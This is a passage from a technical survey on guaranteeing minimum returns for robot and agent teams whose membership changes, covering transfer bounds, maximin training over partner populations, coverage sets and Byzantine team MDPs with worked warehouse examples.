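Errors of 0.01 in each add 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 102 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Mahajan and colleagues state the condition on $\hat\epsilon_P$ for each next state separately, but the argument holds only if the errors summed over all next states stay below $\hat\epsilon_P$. In a warehouse with millions of states, tiny errors can add up to a large one.

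In many team tasks, reward is far from linear in the agents' capabilities. In the predator-prey game in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, agents can catch a prey with health 5 only if their capabilities add up to at least 5. A group with capabilities 1, 1, 1 and 2 succeeds, but if the 2 is replaced with another 1, that small change is enough to make the capture fail, and the team is penalized. For rewards that depend on products of up to $k$ capabilities, their bound on the change in reward grows in proportion to $k2^k$. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that small changes do that much harm.

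### Why the bound grows with the horizon

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between the two teams' optimal returns from any state. In a single step, their rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$, and their next-state probabilities by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total. Any difference in the next state affects all later rewards, which gives

$$\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \gamma(\epsilon_P V_{\text{mid}} + \Delta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma \epsilon_P V_{\text{mid}}}{1-\gamma}$$

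In the worked example, $\epsilon_R = 0.025$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.075$. (The extra $1/\gamma$ in $K$ comes from an artificial start state in the proof and makes little difference.) Reward errors add up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Transition errors add up over as many steps, but each can cause a loss of up to $V_{\text{mid}}$, which also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so their contribution grows with the square of the horizon. If the new robot changed only the rewards, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be about 2.5 out of 100 instead of 378.

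Mahajan and colleagues tested their bounds in a game where agents forage for fruit on an 8×8 grid. The measured losses stayed within the bounds, and the loss from reusing an old policy came close to its bound. But an agent's capabilities in this game are how much each kind of fruit is worth to it, which affects rewards but apparently not movement. The test therefore gives little evidence about the transition term, which is the main source of difficulty.

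Part of the growth is an artefact of the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, the recursion above lets a fresh $\epsilon_P$ of probability go astray at every step, even after the total has passed 1. They instead track how much the two teams' distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_P/2)^t$, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

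With the same errors as before, this gives 2.7 out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 79 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The second figure drops to 72 if the designer takes into account that capabilities are shares. Shares sum to 1, so when none of three shares changes by more than 0.1, the absolute changes total at most 0.2, not 0.3.

Lobel and Parr prove that the rest of the growth is unavoidable for any bound that uses only $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$. Their example translates easily to the warehouse. The old team earns 1 at every step. With the newcomer it earns 0.975, and at each step there is a 3.75% chance that the newcomer permanently blocks the only aisle. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the return falls from 100 to about 21, so a change that looks small at each step can destroy most of the return over a long task. If the old team's return was less than 79, subtracting this loss of 79 leaves no guarantee.

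*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from a better training objective, not from tighter analysis of the same errors. But its version of the lemma suggests that a certifier could also take into account how often the errors occur, because it bounds the loss by a discounted sum of one-step errors over the states that actually occur, whereas the bounds above assume the largest error at every step. If the new robot behaves differently only at crossings, and someone can prove that the new team spends at most 5% of its discounted time there, the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 19 out of 100. The proof has to concern the new team, because a newcomer that causes queues at crossings will also make the team spend more time at them.

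### Equal ability, different conventions

A member's capabilities don't determine which actions it will choose. In the lever game, every player is equally able to pull every lever. If a player who pulls the seventh lever replaces one who pulls the fourth, the capability change and the bound on the loss are both zero, but the team's return falls from 1 to 0.

The theorem is still correct, because $V^*$ is the best return over all joint policies, including the newcomer's part. "Re-planning" means the newcomer adopts a new policy along with everyone else. Even the result on keeping the old policy assumes that the newcomer carries out its predecessor's part. Both assumptions are reasonable when an operator installs its own software on a new robot of a slightly different model, but a robot from another company that runs its own policy satisfies neither.

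A designer can cover that robot by treating its policy as part of the environment that the others face. The transition error then depends on the distance between its policy and its predecessor's, which the next section discusses. In the lever game, the two policies never choose the same action, so the error is as large as it can be.

### Reusing a library of policies

A team that has worked with several partners can keep a policy for each and switch between them. Generalized policy improvement is a method for doing this with a guarantee. It starts with a library $\Pi$ of policies and, for each policy $\pi$, the action values $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which are the expected returns from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library:

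$$\pi'(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_{\pi \in \Pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library if the values are correct for the current task. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* why this condition is easy to meet when only the reward changes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries and collisions, the agent can store the expected discounted total of each feature under each policy. When the weights change, it multiplies the stored totals by the new weights to get the correct values immediately.

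By contrast, new teammates leave the reward unchanged but respond differently to the agent's actions, so those actions lead to different states. The stored totals reflect the old teammates' behavior, and no choice of weights can correct them.

In the game with two objects, one policy in the library was trained with a partner who always grabs the left object, so its values are 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". The other was trained with a partner who always grabs the right object, so its values are the reverse. The highest stored value of each action is then 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it breaks ties by going right, it earns nothing with a partner who also goes right, although the second policy would have succeeded every time.

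The agent would have to re-evaluate every stored policy with the new team to restore the guarantee, and Nigam and colleagues note that this takes many trial interactions. They instead store values for the agent's own contribution, which is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the agent had redrawn its action from its policy. They expect these values to depend less on who the teammates are. The method worked in three simulated games and on real robots, but they say that improvement is still not guaranteed.

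A guarantee that allows for errors in the values is possible in principle. If every stored value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, choosing actions by these values loses at most $2\epsilon$ at each step, or $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With the error of 2.7 from the swap at $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 54, while the maximum possible return is only 10. The method is a sensible way to act with an unfamiliar team, but guaranteeing its performance would require far more accurate values.

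### What theories of learning in open teams prove

Theories of open ad hoc teamwork come with theorems that might seem to fill this gap. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the open team as a coalitional affinity game. Each agent's preference for being in the team is the sum of its affinities for the other members. The designer controls one agent, which tries to act so that no member wants to leave.

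The paper proves three main results. First, a stable solution exists if, in every state, some joint action makes each member at least as well off in the team as alone. Second, the value of a joint action splits into a term for each agent and a term for each pair, which justifies the structure of an earlier learning method. Third, value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimated values, converges to the optimal values.

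The convergence result assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its teammates do not adapt. It also excludes every step at which a teammate joins, so it covers departures but not arrivals. In practice, training includes those steps on the grounds that arrivals are rare, and removing them made little difference to performance.

A proof that learning converges does not bound the return. The theorem establishes that the estimates approach the best values achievable with the teammates the environment supplies, however low those values may be. In the two-robot crate task with a partner who never lifts, value iteration converges immediately to the optimal value of 0.1. The optimum is also an average over the types of teammate that might appear, so the theorem gives no minimum for a particular team. Evidence about larger teams comes from experiments in which an agent trained in teams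 of up to three then played in teams of up to five and nine.

The 2026 axiomatic framework of Wang and colleagues covers several controlled agents. Its central theorem shows that if the members' individual values add up to the team's value, are equal for equal contributors and combine linearly across games, then they are the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The theorem settles how to divide the team's return but doesn't guarantee how large that return will be.

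The evidence that the framework handles unfamiliar partners is again experimental. The new method beat its baseline with unseen conventions in every scenario except the largest. With unseen types of partner, a version that dropped the requirement that individual values add up did about as well or better in most cases. These results are averages over 128 episodes and five training runs, so they don't establish a guaranteed return.

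### Turnover among self-interested players

An older result in game theory bounds the outcome while the population keeps changing. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies a game that $n$ players repeat for many rounds. After each round, each player leaves with probability $p$ and, if so, is replaced by a newcomer. An adversary may choose what the newcomers want.

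Each player tries only to raise its own payoff. The theorems assume that players learn well enough to have low adaptive regret, which means that over any long stretch of rounds, a player does nearly as well as the best single action for that stretch would have done. A player stays for $1/p$ rounds on average, so it has time to learn if $p$ is small.

The game must also be "smooth", which limits how much selfish behaviour can harm the group, and it must have a near-optimal solution in which each player's part seldom changes. The exact optimum often changes too much, because one arrival in an auction can alter the best allocation for everybody. A greedy allocation that sorts bids into coarse bands and serves the highest first changes much less and is worth nearly half the optimum.

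For auctions in which each bidder wants one item, the result is that total welfare, the value of the items to those who win them, is on average at least $1/(4(1+3\varepsilon))$ of the optimum, provided that

$$p \le \frac{\rho^2 \varepsilon^2}{96(1+\varepsilon)^2\, C_R^2\, \log_{1+\varepsilon}(1/\rho)\, \ln(NT)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero value that a bidder places on an item, on a scale up to 1. The optimum must average at least $\rho$ per item. $N$ is the number of bids open to a player, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $C_R$ is the learning algorithm's constant, which is below 2. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, up to 1/3, to trade welfare against turnover.

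The number of players, $n$, does not appear in the condition. This improves on the obvious argument, in which everyone starts learning afresh after each announced change, because that argument requires $p$ to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. But the permitted turnover is still tiny. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$, $\rho = 0.1$, $C_R = 1$, 10,000 possible bids and a billion rounds, $p$ can be at most about $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so each player must stay for an average of at least about 37 million rounds. The guarantee is one eighth of the optimal welfare.

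Lykouris and colleagues also analyze traffic, which is closer to the warehouse. Players choose routes, and the delay on each road segment grows linearly with the number of players using it. The expected total delay is at most about 2.5 times the optimum. The turnover this bound allows depends only weakly on the number of players, but it falls with the tenth power of the number of segments.

A team of robots with frozen policies does not meet the conditions, because its members do not learn after deployment. A team with a Byzantine member does not meet them either. Newcomers may have any goal, but they must pursue it competently, and a hijacked robot that blocks an aisle need not have low regret, however its payoff is defined. The rounds are also separate games, so a jam in one round does not carry over to the next, whereas in a warehouse it would.

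## Guaranteeing a minimum return over a set of anticipated partners

The capability bounds do not cover a robot from another company that runs its own policy. If the designer can list the policies such a robot might run, a more direct method is to train to maximize the lowest return over the list. Villin and colleagues developed this method for ad hoc teamwork.

### A game against the worst mixture of partners

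The method starts with a finite population of partner policies. Villin and colleagues train these partners in small separate groups so each group develops its own conventions. They also give each partner its own reward function by varying the weight on other players' rewards and on penalties.

They then form every possible team from these partners and copies of the designer's policy $\pi$. A scenario $\sigma$ specifies how many places the copies fill and which partners fill the rest. With ten partner policies, a team of two has 11 scenarios, one for each partner and one in which the policy plays with a copy of itself. A team of four has 286. $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average return of the copies, which equals the team return when all members share one reward.

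If $\beta$ is a probability distribution over scenarios, the designer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\beta}\; \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi,\sigma)$$

For a fixed policy, the sum is a weighted average, so it is smallest when $\beta$ puts all its weight on the worst scenario. The inner minimum is therefore the policy's guaranteed return over the list. A second version of the game replaces each return with the regret against the best response in that scenario and minimizes the largest regret. This avoids the excessive caution seen in the crate task.

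The distribution matters because training against only the current worst partner can make the agent cycle between policies. In the two-object game, an agent that meets a partner who always goes left learns to go right. The worst partner is then the one who always goes right, so the agent learns to go left, and so on. Under the worst-case distribution, which gives each partner a probability of 1/2, no policy succeeds more than half the time.

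Villin and colleagues warn that finding this distribution and training a best response to it is not enough. In the two-object game, every policy earns exactly 1/2 against the even mixture, including always going right, which has a guaranteed return of zero.

### When the game has a value

A game of this kind has a value if the order of "max" and "min" makes no difference. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) proved in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that the game has a value when a single agent faces a finite set of possible environments. Villin and colleagues apply this result to partners.

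The proof is short. In an episode of fixed length with finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies $d$. A policy that randomizes is equivalent to a lottery $\phi$ over them, so its expected return is

$$U(\pi,\beta) = \sum_{d}\sum_{\sigma} \phi(d)\, U(d,\sigma)\, \beta(\sigma)$$

This expression is linear in $\phi$ and in $\beta$. It is the expected payoff of a two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, so the game has a value by the minimax theorem.

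For any distribution $\beta$ over the listed partners, the best return against $\beta$ is an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. If the game has a value, the lowest of these limits equals the security value. A designer can therefore prove that a policy is optimal for the list by finding a $\beta$ whose limit equals the return the policy guarantees.

Villin and colleagues state the result for any number of copies, but their argument works only for one. When two copies randomize separately, their probabilities multiply, so the return is no longer linear in $\phi$. In the task with two exits, suppose the two healthy robots are copies, and the listed partners are one that always blocks the left exit and one that always blocks the right. The copies can guarantee at most 0.25, by tossing separate coins. But against any known $\beta$, both can head for the exit that is more likely to be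 open and get at least 0.5. The upper limit from $\beta$ therefore never falls below 0.5, although the security value is 0.25.

### Training, and what neural networks lose

Villin and colleagues solve the game by gradient descent-ascent. They start with a random policy and equal probabilities for all scenarios, then repeat three steps:

1. Estimate the policy's return in every scenario.
2. Subtract a small multiple of each scenario's return from its probability, then adjust the results so that they form a probability distribution again. Scenarios with low returns gain weight. (In the regret version, scenarios with high regret do.)
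3. Change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises its average return under the current distribution.

The output is the policy from a randomly chosen round. A convergence proof exists for simple policies when the team contains one copy of the policy. For scenarios with more copies, Villin and colleagues fill the other places with slightly older versions of the policy, so that these versions behave almost like fixed partners.

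The theory is much weaker for neural networks. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) studies a game of the same form, with training levels instead of partners. They point out that a network's return is not a concave function of its weights, so the minimax theorem does not apply to the weights. Earlier guarantees held only if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and nothing ensured that it would. The guarantee in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still depends on this condition.

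To prove convergence, Monette and colleagues reward the adversary for spreading its probabilities and update these probabilities much faster than the policy. But training converges only to a point where small steps no longer help either side much, and the return there can be low. In the two-robot crate task, two copies of a policy that always carries earn 0.2. Lifting slightly more often lowers their return, although they would earn 1 if both always lifted. The proof also requires restrictions on the network and on how the algorithm estimates its gradients, some of which Monette and colleagues drop in practice because performance is better without them.

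A designer can still certify a minimum return for a network trained this way. Because the list of scenarios is finite, the designer can evaluate the network in each one and take the lowest return. The returns can be computed exactly in a small game, or estimated from sampled episodes with a stated confidence in a large one. However, the designer no longer has a proof that no other policy has a higher guaranteed return.

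### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a prisoner's dilemma small enough to compute everything exactly. Two players choose three times whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Unlike teammates, the players don't share a reward, so the return is the player's own payoff, averaged over both players when the policy is paired with its copy.

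The nine listed partners include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, several that copy or reverse their opponent's last move, and one that acts at random. The test set has 512 new partners, sampled at random from policies close to the listed ones.

| Training method | Lowest return, listed | Worst regret, listed | Lowest return, new | Worst regret, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 3.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
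| Minimax regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform mixture of scenarios | 2.00 | 4.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 0.47 | 10.19 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

No policy can guarantee a return above 3.00, because it can earn at most 1 per round against a partner who always defects. The maximin policy guarantees 3.00 by defecting most of the time. Its regret of 9 comes from playing with a copy of itself, where each earns 3 but would have earned 12 if both had cooperated. This pairing involves no outside partner, so its return and regret stay the same on the test set.

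The guarantee of 3 doesn't depend on the list of partners either, because the payoffs alone ensure that a player who always defects earns at least 1 per round with any partner. The more informative result is that regret training lowers the guaranteed return by 0.74 but cuts the worst regret by more than half.

### Partners close to the listed ones

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for unlisted partners, provided each is close to a listed one. Let $\mu$ be a listed partner and $\nu$ an unlisted one, and suppose that after every history, the absolute differences between their action probabilities sum to at most $\epsilon$. We can then simulate the two partners side by side so that, as long as their histories match, they choose different actions with probability at most $\epsilon/2$ at each step.

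Until the first difference, the two teams have identical histories and earn identical rewards. The probability of a difference by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon/2$. From then on, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the teams' rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$ per step. Over an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, this gives

$$|U(\pi,\nu) - U(\pi,\mu)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t\epsilon}{2} R_{\max} \;=\; \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1) R_{\max}}{4} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\, T^2 R_{\max}}{2}$$

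The last expression is the bound that Villin and colleagues state. (Their written proof omits a term at the final step. The bound still holds when rewards are never negative, but otherwise $T^2$ must become $T(T+1)$.) If every partner in deployment lies within $\epsilon$ of a listed one, the guaranteed return of any fixed policy falls by at most this amount. Its worst-case regret can rise by up to twice as much, because the benchmark can change too.

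For rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is $T$, so the bound is vacuous once the allowance $\epsilon T^2/2$ reaches $T$, at $\epsilon = 2/T$. At that distance, the unlisted partner departs from the listed one about once per episode on average, and in the worst case covered by the proof, the team loses all later reward after one departure. For a 500-step episode, the bound becomes vacuous at $\epsilon = 0.004$. To keep the allowance to at most a tenth of the maximum return, the designer would need $\epsilon \le 0.0004$.

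The new partners in the prisoner's dilemma were within $\epsilon = 0.5$ of listed ones. With $T = 3$ and $R_{\max} = 5$, the allowance is $0.5 \times 9 \times 5/2 = 11.25$, while the guaranteed return is only 3. The sharper expression with $T(T+1)/4$ still gives an allowance of 7.5. Because both allowances exceed the guaranteed return, the bound gives no useful guarantee for these partners, and the only evidence of performance with them comes from tests on a sample.

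Random sampling overestimated the regret-trained policy's minimum return. The policy's lowest return was 2.26 with the listed partners and 2.78 with the 512 new partners drawn at random. But each listed partner is at distance zero from itself, so it belongs to the set from which the new partners were drawn. The true minimum over that set is therefore at most 2.26.

### The cooking experiment

The second experiment uses Collaborative Cooking, a game from the Melting Pot test suite in which two chefs prepare and deliver tomato soup. Each chef sees only the part of the kitchen around it, and each delivery earns both chefs 20 points. Villin and colleagues created one population of ten partners for training and another ten for testing, using the same procedure with a different random seed. They ran each method three times in each of two kitchens. The table gives means and standard errors over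 the three runs, combining results from both kitchens.

| Training method | Average return, training partners | Lowest return, training partners | Average return, held-out partners | Lowest return, held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 |
| Uniform mixture of scenarios | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 |
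| Self-play | 124.8 ± 26.4 | 15.7 ± 10.5 | 117.4 ± 12.5 | 6.7 ± 3.5 |

Maximin training roughly doubled the lowest return with held-out partners compared with uniform training. But the maximin policy's lowest return still fell by 71%, from 225.3 with its training partners to 66.0 with the held-out ones. With a third set of partners, the standard Melting Pot scenarios, its lowest return was 224.9, so a designer who tested only on those scenarios would have concluded that the guarantee carried over almost perfectly.

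Part of the advantage over uniform training probably comes from faster learning. Uniform training directly optimizes the average return with the training partners, yet maximin training scored higher on that measure too, so uniform training had not reached its optimum. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting weight between scenarios acts as a curriculum. There were also only three runs, all with the same two populations, so the standard errors don't include the variation from training a new set of partners. That variation matters most for a claim about unseen partners.

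### Choosing which partners to list

One way to choose training partners is to group them by how the agent should respond. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024) define a coverage set as a set of policies for the agent that contains a best response to every possible partner. A minimum coverage set is one that loses this property if any policy is removed. They propose training the agent with one partner for each policy in such a set.

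In the two-robot crate task, the partner's probability $q$ of lifting can take any value from 0 to 1, but two policies, lifting and carrying, form a minimum coverage set. Lifting is a best response when $q$ is at least 0.1, and carrying is a best response when $q$ is at most 0.1. The agent can therefore learn both responses from just two training partners, one that always lifts and one that never does.

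Learning every response does not guarantee the return seen in training, because partners who call for the same response can be very different to work with. One of the games in Rahman and colleagues' experiments shows this. Each player picks A, B or C, and the team's reward is:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent picks B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
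| Agent picks C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The minimum coverage set is "always A", "always B" and "always C", which earn 10, 6 and 6 respectively with a partner who always makes the matching choice. With a partner who picks A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, the agent earns 3.75 on average by picking A or B and 4 by picking C. The best response is therefore in the set, but it earns less than the agent earned with any of its training partners.

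Finding the whole set is also difficult. In a finite environment, the set of all deterministic policies is a coverage set, but it is usually too large to search. Rahman and colleagues instead train a chosen number of agent–partner pairs together. Each pair must earn a high return, and that return must be higher than either member earns with a member of another pair. The method found all three policies in the game above, where two earlier methods found two. In a foraging task with three objects, the minimum coverage set is the six orders in which the team can collect them. The method found five of these orders in three of four runs and four orders in the remaining run.

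Every run missed at least one order, even in a task where the full set was known. In a warehouse, nobody would know how many orders a run had missed. The paper measures robustness by average return with hand-written partners, so its results do not guarantee a minimum return either.

### Generating partners that expose weaknesses

More recent methods search for partners with whom the current agent does badly. In ROTATE, Wang and colleagues alternate between training a new partner to maximize the agent's regret and retraining the agent with all the partners found so far.

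A partner trained only to maximize regret may simply refuse to cooperate. To prevent this, the objective also rewards the partner for the return it can reach with its best response, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Let $R^{\max}$ be the highest return any partner can reach with its best response, and $R^{\min}$ the lowest return the current agent gets with any partner. In the basic version of the objective, a partner that maximizes it can reach at least

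$$\frac{\lambda R^{\max} + R^{\min}}{\lambda + 1}$$

with its best response. If returns run from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 ensures a competence of at least 0.5. This is a guarantee about the training partners, not about the agent.

The basic objective also covers only the start of an episode, so a partner can still learn to sabotage the task once it notices an unfamiliar teammate. ROTATE therefore rewards competence in every situation that arises in training. In a small game with an action that ends the task at a loss, partners trained with the basic objective chose that action with an average probability of 0.21 at a weight of 5. With the ROTATE objective, sufficiently high weights reduced the probability to zero.

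Wang and colleagues tested the agents with 9 to 13 unseen partners in each of six tasks. ROTATE's lowest return ranged from 34% to 79% of the estimated best-response return across the tasks. In five of them, it was the highest minimum among the seven methods. During training, however, the agent meets its past partners with equal probability, so it maximizes its average return with them. Wang and colleagues preferred this to training on the worst partners because some regret is irreducible, as in the two-object game, and training could stall on it. The resulting policy tends to be robust but has no proved minimum return, even with the partners it trained with.

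A language model can also write the partners. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ask a model to describe distinct styles of play and then turn each description into a program. They trained agents in Overcooked, a cooking game similar to the one above, with between one and eight distinct partners and tested them with four hand-written ones. With one or two distinct training partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the lowest score averaged up to 39.

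The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the main comparison, the lowest score in Overcooked averaged 31.2 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The written descriptions are also an unreliable guide to the partners. The programs followed their descriptions in about two thirds of trials, as judged by the same model that wrote the programs.

### Showing that the list covers deployment

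In the cooking experiment, the lowest return fell by 71% with held-out partners, even though they came from the same generator as the listed partners and were therefore only a mild test of coverage. A designer relying on a guarantee over a list of partners needs an argument that the partners in deployment will be on the list or close to it.

It is very hard to guarantee that an arbitrary partner is within $\epsilon$ of a listed one. The distance between two partners is the largest difference between them after any history, so two deterministic partners that choose differently in a single situation are at the maximum distance, 2. If $\epsilon$ is less than 1, no listed partner can be within $\epsilon$ of both. The list then needs a separate entry for every deterministic partner that might appear, and even a very simple robot can have billions of deterministic policies.

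Records of a partner's past behaviour can't establish the distance either, because they contain only the histories that occurred. The chef in the corridor kitchen behaves like any competent cook until someone comes too close. The designer could ignore that situation only with a proof that the agent never comes too close, since the derivation of the bound compares the partners only along histories the team can reach.

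In a very small game, the designer can list every deterministic policy a partner could follow. A partner in the three-round prisoner's dilemma faces one situation in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, depending on the opponent's earlier choices. These seven situations give $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and any partner who randomizes is equivalent to a lottery over them. The lowest return over these 128 is therefore a guaranteed minimum for every possible partner, which the 512 random partners could not provide. But the list also includes partners who hold a veto, so the guaranteed minimum can be no higher than the return they allow.

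For larger systems, the most practical way to make the list accurate is to control who joins the team. A warehouse operator can admit only robots that run approved software and check the version before each shift. The certificate then covers every approved robot. It also covers a robot chosen at random from this group at the start of an episode, because the expected return under a random choice is at least the expected return with the worst robot in the group.

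The guarantee covers a switch from one approved policy to another during an episode only if the scenarios include it. With ten policies and one switch in 500 steps, including these switches adds 45,000 cases. The guarantee does not cover a robot that breaks down or is hijacked after passing the check. To cover a hijacked robot, the partner set has to contain every possible behaviour.

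## Computing the guarantee when some members may be adversarial

A hijacked robot can follow any rule. Suppose it has two possible actions at each of ten steps, in any of ten states, after hearing any of four plans for the team. It then has $2^{400}$ deterministic rules, far too many to list. Working backward from the last step makes it feasible to find the worst one, because this requires comparing only two actions at a time. In this example, it takes 800 evaluations of expected outcomes.

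### The Byzantine team MDP

Sun and Wang call this setting a Byzantine team MDP. A central planner sees the full state $s$ and announces a planned joint action $a$. A fixed coalition $B$ of members hears the plan and replaces its own part with any actions $u$. The planner does not know which members are in $B$. The environment then executes $(a_{-B}, u)$, where $a_{-B}$ is the honest members' part of the plan. The planner observes the reward and the next state but not $u$.

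The coalition may randomize, remember the whole episode and choose when to interfere. It cannot alter the other members' actions or foresee chance events.

The calculation is simplest for one given coalition. Let $V_h(s)$ be the highest return the team can guarantee from step $h$ onward, starting in state $s$. After the last step $H$ there is nothing left to earn, so $V_{H+1}(s) = 0$. For earlier steps,

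$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R + V_{h+1}(S') \,\big|\, s, (a_{-B}, u)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward at step $h$ and $S'$ is the next state. This is the robust Bellman backup. For each plan, it finds the replacement that leaves the team with the least, counting both the immediate reward and the guaranteed future return. It then picks the plan for which that amount is highest.

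The future term matters because an attacker may do the most damage by waiting. Suppose the team can earn 0.3 per step by sending deliveries through a side aisle that the hijacked robot cannot reach. The team normally earns 1 per step in the main aisle, but the hijacked robot can interfere there. It can slow the team, which cuts that step's reward to 0.5, or it can let one delivery through and then trap the other robots, so that they earn 1 at that step and nothing for the rest of the episode.

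With one step left, the main aisle guarantees 0.5 and the side aisle 0.3. With two steps left, the main aisle guarantees 1, whether the attacker slows the team twice or traps it at once, and the side aisle guarantees $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. With three steps left, the main aisle still guarantees only 1, because the attacker will trap the team, but the side aisle guarantees $0.3 + 1 = 1.3$. Each earlier step adds 0.3, so over ten steps the team can guarantee 3.4 by using the side aisle eight times and then the main aisle twice. Testing the main aisle only against an attacker that minimizes each step's reward would show a return of 5 over the ten steps, although the true guarantee is 1.

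Sun and Wang prove that $V_1$ at the initial state is exactly the best return the team can guarantee against $B$. Randomizing does not help the coalition, because an average over several replacements is never lower than the worst of them. It does not help the team either. The coalition responds after hearing the plan, so a team that mixes plans gets an average of their worst cases, which is never higher than the best of them. An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic and depend only on the step and the state. (If the team uses a policy with memory, the worst attack on it may need memory too, but such a policy cannot guarantee more.)

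The same problem can be written as a turn-based game in which the team moves first and the coalition replies, so programs such as PRISM-games should be able to solve small cases. The conversion doubles the number of steps and adds a position for each pair of state and plan.

### Rectangularity

The backup comes from the theory of robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition and reward laws from a known set. Here, each combination of step, state and plan has its own set, which contains one law for each replacement $u$ and all mixtures of those laws. The whole family is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the adversary's choice for one combination never restricts its choice for another.

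Rectangularity allows the calculation to take the minimum one step at a time. A Byzantine coalition satisfies it because the coalition can interfere any number of times and is not committed to a course of action. Sun and Wang also show that the coalition can produce every choice of laws in the family and no others, so using the robust MDP does not make the guarantee more conservative.

An attacker with a limited budget violates the condition, because its options depend on how much it has already used. Suppose a jamming device can ruin any delivery, but its battery lasts for only two rounds out of ten. If each round's delivery earns 1, the team is guaranteed 8. The rectangular calculation allows the device to ruin all ten deliveries, so it gives a valid but useless lower bound of 0. When evaluating a fixed policy, the designer can fix this by adding the remaining charge to the state, so that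 the attacker's options at each step again depend only on the state.

### Attackers that cannot see the plan

An attacker that must act at the same time as the team has to choose one replacement, or one mixture of replacements, for all plans. Its choices for different plans in the same state are then linked, although those in different states remain independent. This weaker condition is called $s$-rectangularity. If the planner draws each plan $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the backup becomes

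$$V_h(s) = \max_{p}\; \min_{u}\; \sum_{a} p(a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[R + V_{h+1}(S') \,\big|\, s, (a_{-B}, u)\big]$$

There is now a small zero-sum game at each step and state, which linear programming can solve. The best $p$ may have to be random, as in the bit game. The attacker may know these probabilities but not the draw.

If the controller broadcasts the whole plan, a hijacked robot knows all of it and is an insider. If the controller sends each robot only its own instruction, a hijacked robot still knows part of the plan, so the fully blind model, which assumes it knows none, is too optimistic. In both cases, the value computed for an insider is a lower bound on the team's performance.

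### Naming a carrier

The following task shows how much these assumptions matter. Three robots play ten rounds. In each round, the planner picks one robot to carry the shelf alone, and the team earns 1 if the shelf arrives. Two robots are honest and always deliver the shelf, but the third is faulty and may drop it. Everyone sees the result of each round.

| Which robot is faulty | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
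|---|---|---|
| Always the same one, known to the planner | Name another robot | 10 |
| Always the same one, unknown | Name one robot until it fails, then switch | 9 |
| Can change each round, before the planner draws a name | Draw the carrier at random each round | 6.67 |
| Can change each round, after hearing the name | Any | 0 |

If the fault stays with one robot, the planner can identify that robot from its first failure and never names it again. The faulty robot might deliver for several rounds before it drops a shelf, but those deliveries count too, so the team loses at most one round.

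The figure of 9 holds in every run. If the planner draws the first carrier at random, it picks the faulty robot with probability 1/3, so the expected loss is at most 1/3 and the guaranteed expected return rises to 9.67. No policy can do better, because if each robot is equally likely to be faulty, the first carrier fails with probability 1/3 whatever the planner does. Randomizing helps even against an insider because the faulty robot was determined before the draw. Sun and Wang's result on deterministic plans is consistent with this, since it concerns one given coalition.

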